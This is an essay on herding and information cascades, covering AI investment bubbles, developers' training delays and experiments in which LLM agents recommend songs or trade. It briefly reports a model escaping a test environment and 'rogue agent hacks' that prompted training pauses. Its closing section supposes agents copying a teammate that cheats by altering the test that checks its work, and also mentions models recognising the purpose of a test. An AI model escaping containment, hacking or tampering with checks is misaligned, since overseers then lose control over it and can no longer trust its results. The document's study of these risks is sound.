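The economists acknowledge that journalists warn of bubbles far too often, and their index looks for warnings that are louder than usual. Even if it correctly detects a bubble, it can't identify why prices are too high. Investors can push prices too high by copying one another's judgement, but also through overconfidence, through fund managers' fear of looking foolish, or by buying shares that they hope to sell to someone more optimistic. In theory, a true cascade is also least likely in listed shares, because their prices rise as people buy.

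The warnings may even be slight evidence against a cascade, because even modest public bad news should be enough to break one. If investors kept buying through months of unusually prominent warnings, something more robust than a cascade may have kept them invested. Alternatively, they may have heard so many false alarms that they learned nothing from these warnings.

On 1 December 2026 Wilkins suggested that the bubble might already be bursting. The Bank for International Settlements had warned in June that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long investment bust, according to Fortune.

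A sudden fall in share prices would be evidence of a cascade only if the news behind it were small. Disappointing returns across the industry would be large news, and investors who had never copied anyone could all sell on the same day in response. The contest model also allows for a sharp bust, because disappointing revenue hits every firm at once and debt forces some of them to sell. Share prices are also only indirect evidence about the decision at issue, which is whether firms build and adopt AI.

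### Anthropic's training delay

A developer that acts differently from its rivals offers a more direct test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

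If developers train at full speed mainly because they take one another's speed as evidence that training fast is wise, a well-informed rival that stops should make the others less confident. Those with private doubts should then slow down too, and none should speed up.

Under the contest reading, rivals could either speed up or slow down when one firm slows down. In the two-firm contest described earlier, if one firm cuts its spending from 25 to 16, the other does best to cut its own from 25 to 24. With four firms, if one cuts from 18.75 to 12.5, each of the others does best to raise its spending to about 20.7, provided the remaining two don't change theirs. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution, though a delay of a few weeks is a weak commitment. Rivals speeding up would therefore count against a cascade, but rivals slowing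 down would fit both readings.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lotz reported no new delay by OpenAI to match Anthropic's. In their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The essay appeared within hours of the announcement, so it can't show much about what OpenAI learned from Anthropic's decision.

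OpenAI had also slowed down first, pausing training of its most advanced models in August after one escaped a closed test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause that had lasted several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan 2026) traced that pause to two incidents Anthropic had reported in late July. Each company therefore had its own reason to worry, even though the sequence looks like copying. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown that September, Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed (CNA 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*), but their public agreement was not binding.

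Anthropic's published reasons make the November delay even harder to interpret. Carol had to guess Ann's and Bob's reasons, but Amodei explained his in more than 4,000 words, so a rival that slowed down afterwards might have found his arguments convincing without inferring anything from the delay. He also said that no incident had prompted it, and a rival that believed him would have learned little about the danger from the delay itself. Anthropic's finances also complicate the interpretation, because it had enough cash to afford to wait. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had made its stock market debut eleven days before the delay, after a share offering that raised $81 billion.

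Amodei also wants rivals to follow Anthropic's example, and he describes a way to get them to do so through payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices because they wanted to hire such people.

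In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's own racing also pushes others to race. He likes the recruiting method but sees a risk that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters to the people they hope to hire. Those companies would be making the same mistake as an investor who takes a promoter for an ordinary adopter.

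## Experiments with AI agents

Outsiders rarely know what a company believed before it saw its rivals act. With LLM agents, an experimenter can control what evidence each agent starts with, who moves first and how much each agent sees of earlier choices. She can also rerun the whole group with one thing changed, or ask an agent what it would do with a high signal and what it would do with a low one. If both answers are the same, the agent's action doesn't depend on its signal. This is the sign of a cascade that is hardest to observe in other settings.

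The results so far seem to conflict. Agents that recommend songs follow the crowd much more than people do, while agents that trade shares hardly follow it, even when they would profit from doing so.

### Songs and running totals

Hashemi and colleagues adapted the Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants listened to 48 songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked, and some could see how often others had downloaded each song. For the LLM version, the researchers generated 48 new songs, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

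Each model's agents were divided among 17 separate "worlds". In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's choices. In eight weak-influence worlds, each with 720 agents, the agents saw a running total of recommendations for every title. Eight strong-influence worlds also listed the most recommended titles first. The experiment used 168,480 agents across 13 models.

The independent world shows what a model's agents prefer when left alone. The researchers measured how far each influenced world moved away from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

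D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influenced world and qᵢ is its share in the independent one. D is zero if the shares are identical. If two songs have equal shares in the independent world but split 90 to 10 in the influenced one, D is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

All 13 models moved away from their independent choices once agents could see the totals. On average they diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. Models that reason before answering diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and a less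 certain −0.55 under weak influence. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these and might herd less on such a simple task. But the researchers warn that harder tasks, or agents that argue with and reward one another, could increase herding.

Early choices strongly affected later ones in some models. Under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents predicted the songs' later shares with a correlation of 0.998. Shares in the independent world predicted shares under influence with a correlation of only 0.118. People under weak influence showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.316 for the first 30 listeners' choices and 0.740 for shares in the independent world.

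People's choices also self-corrected, moving back towards what people would have chosen independently. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and compared both halves with the independent ranking. Among people, the second half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among LLM agents, it was closer in some worlds and further away in others, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. The agents might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

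The comparison with people is rough. The agents read lyrics while people heard music, they recommended songs while people downloaded them, and they always examined exactly four songs. The researchers treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. People are also known to favour whatever is at the top of a list much more than most of these models do, so part of the human herding under strong influence may have come from list position rather than popularity. This probably makes the gap between people and agents look smaller than it is.

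### Popularity without a right answer

"Cumulative advantage", where early success brings attention, which brings more success, describes these results better than "cascade". They don't fit the formal definition of a cascade, for two reasons. Carol copies Ann and Bob because they are probably right about the technology, but no song was the right one to recommend. The agents also received no private signals, so nobody can check whether they ignored them.

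Attention alone could produce much of the divergence. If every agent reads only the four songs with the highest totals and judges the lyrics for itself, those four songs will get all the recommendations, even though no agent deferred to others about a song it read. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs, divergence under strong influence fell by more than a third, as expected if attention explains part of it. Attention probably doesn't explain all of it, because the agents could still see the totals while they judged the lyrics.

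The human worlds don't look like cascades either. In a cascade, popularity can't move back towards what people would choose independently unless new information arrives from outside. In the Music Lab it did move back, so later listeners were still judging the songs for themselves.

### Traders who ignore the crowd

Unlike the song experiment, the trading experiment has a right answer and a private signal of known accuracy. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four LLMs play a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had earlier run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Eight traders act in turn, and before each trade they all state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one.

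In one version, the price moves with every trade, and in theory nobody should ever ignore their signal. The professionals still chose to buy or sell regardless of their signal in 19 per cent of their decisions, and the LLMs did so in 9 per cent. In a second version, the price moves slowly because the dealer doubts that there is any news, so copying other traders is sometimes profitable. The figures in that version were 12 per cent for the professionals and zero for the LLMs.

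Even the 9 per cent involved no copying, because in every case the LLMs traded against the crowd. Their explanations suggest that they did so because they ignored the information in earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the agent valued the asset using only its own signal, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. After two purchases the price is about 84.5, so an agent that values the asset this way will sell whatever its signal. But the two purchases were evidence of the asset's value, and an agent that took them into account would value it at about 93 after a good signal and buy. Hansen and Lee classify these decisions as cascades because the action is the same for both signals. The stricter definition requires that ignoring the signal be the best choice, so under it these decisions are mistakes.

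Hansen and Lee tested whether the moving price explained why the LLMs didn't herd by running a third version, in which the price stays at 50. This is in effect the game Ann, Bob and Carol play. Copying would have been the best choice in 38 per cent of decisions, yet the LLMs followed their own signals more than 99 per cent of the time. An LLM in Carol's place would have rejected the technology on a low signal, and Dan would have learned something from that choice.

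The desire for profit doesn't explain the result either. Hansen and Lee told agents to act as professional traders or as perfectly rational ones, and in another test raised the value of the game's currency to a million pounds a unit. Neither made much difference. Telling the agents when herding was optimal did. With the price fixed, they then herded in 44 per cent of all decisions, out of the 51 per cent in which herding was optimal. So the agents could copy others when told it was optimal, but they seldom inferred this from the trades on their own.

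The form of the evidence is probably a better explanation. A trader had a signal with a stated accuracy and could calculate a valuation from it in one line of arithmetic. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles had no such figure for its own taste, and the only numbers it saw were other agents' recommendations. In both experiments, the agents may have relied on whatever information was easiest to use. The experiments also used different models, and nobody has yet run both tasks on the same ones.

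An agent may not use its assigned signal as intended, though. The original game used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee switched to red for good and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions were backwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, Llama 3 sometimes followed the herd, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected.

### How agents weigh new evidence

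People also rely too much on their own signals, though less than these LLMs do. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 laboratory experiments on learning from others' choices. When the evidence favoured following others over their own signal, participants did so less than half the time. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. If Carol has a low signal, the odds that it is wrong are only about 1.3 to one, so a typical participant in her place would have followed it, and choices in the line would have stayed informative for longer.

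In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an LLM. Their agents decided one after another whether to buy a new car, using earlier buyers' decisions and a private message of known reliability. The researchers also gave the model a starting belief and a new signal, then compared its revised belief with the one Bayes' rule requires. The model changed its belief too little when the signal agreed with the starting belief and too much when the signal disagreed. As a result, public belief had to be stronger than it would for Bayesian agents before the LLM agents would ignore a contrary private message.

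A Bayesian Carol starts at 0.75, gets a low signal, drops to 0.57 and still adopts. If she overreacts and drops to 0.45, she rejects, and the cascade never begins. Overreaction is an error for the individual, but it can help the group because people's choices continue to reveal their private evidence. However, when the car was bad and most signals were unfavourable, occasional favourable messages kept raising the agents' confidence in it, so they learned the truth more slowly than Bayesian buyers would.

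These measurements come from one model, EXAONE Deep 32B. Arghal and colleagues checked that its reported beliefs matched its behaviour. The model nearly always bought when it put the chance of a good car above one half, and it would pay for a bet on the car's quality only when the price was below its stated probability.

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove that a sequence of LLM agents will start a cascade in finite time, even if the agents share a limited number of their private observations. In each agent, an LLM reduces a text, such as a product review, to a simple observation. A separate program then combines that observation with earlier decisions by Bayes' rule and picks the action. Because the Bayesian reasoning is built in, the theorem doesn't predict what an LLM will do when it weighs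 the crowd's choices itself, so it doesn't contradict the findings above.

In practice, engineers often pass an LLM's output to a conventional statistical program. A company that did this to make its agents more rational could introduce cascades that the LLMs alone would have avoided. Jain and Krishnamurthy propose delaying the cascade by having agents reveal their private observations for a while, though this sacrifices some privacy.

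### Reading a tally and joining a discussion

Some reported herding may come from how researchers present the crowd's opinions to agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with LLMs and reruns a herding experiment. In the original experiment, an agent answered a multiple-choice question and then read how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, it joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. The odds of switching answers were about 1.5 times as high when agents read the counts as when they joined the discussion, and in some set-ups the herd effect vanished in the discussion version.

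The auditors conclude that the original effect was probably an artefact. One reason they give is that a bare tally closely resembles famous conformity experiments, so a model may recognise the test and produce the textbook result. When they showed six recent models the instructions from the audited studies, the models identified the purpose of the simulation 65 per cent of the time.

But the rerun changed two things at once, because the discussion let the agents interact and also made the test harder to recognise. When the auditors introduced such changes separately in a different experiment, on friendships and enmities, interaction alone had a negligible effect and hiding the purpose had a large one. Another, simpler explanation for the smaller herd effect is that people in a discussion give reasons. Cascades depend on reasons staying hidden, so cascade theory predicts less copying when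 agents can talk.

The objection about recognition is strongest when researchers use LLMs as stand-ins for people. In studies of how deployed agents behave, a tally may be realistic, because recommendation systems often work with counts. The agents in the song experiment also produced the totals themselves.

A simulation can also get the average effect right and still be a poor guide to cascades. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had LLMs repeat nine experiments from operations management. In one, some customers know how good the product is when they join a queue, so everyone else takes a short wait as a bad sign. Across all nine, the LLMs largely reproduced the direction of the human effects but often not the spread of individual responses. The spread is crucial for a cascade because the few people who go against the crowd reveal the most. A simulated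 crowd would look more locked in than a real one if it had too few such people, and less if it had too many.

### If agents copied cheating

Copying would matter more if agents copied misconduct. Hashemi and colleagues think herding could also play a part in unauthorised conspiracies among agents, though the agents in their experiment only recommended songs. For example, an agent might copy a teammate that cheats on a task, perhaps by altering the test that checks its work, after seeing the result accepted.

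Seeing a cheat accepted shows an agent that cheating works, which is information about payoffs. It may also suggest that whoever runs the task permits the shortcut. An agent that draws either conclusion is learning from what it saw, as Carol does, although it has seen the result of the action as well as the action. Cheating may also seem normal in the team. An agent that cheats because its teammates do is conforming, and may conform even if it has good evidence that cheating is wrong.

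An experimenter could help separate these explanations by letting agents see the cheat rejected instead. If agents copy because they have learned that cheating is rewarded or allowed, seeing it rejected should stop most of them. A rejection should also break a cascade, since it is contrary public news. A weak effect would therefore count against both explanations. It would be better explained by a norm or by plain imitation, in which the example puts an idea into the agent's context that it would not have come up with alone. However, the effect might also be weak because agents thought only this particular cheat was clumsy and expected to do better themselves.

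If agents learn from what gets accepted, anyone running a team of them should be able to stop bad work from spreading by rejecting it, but if agents simply imitate, that person would have to hide the attempt from the other agents.
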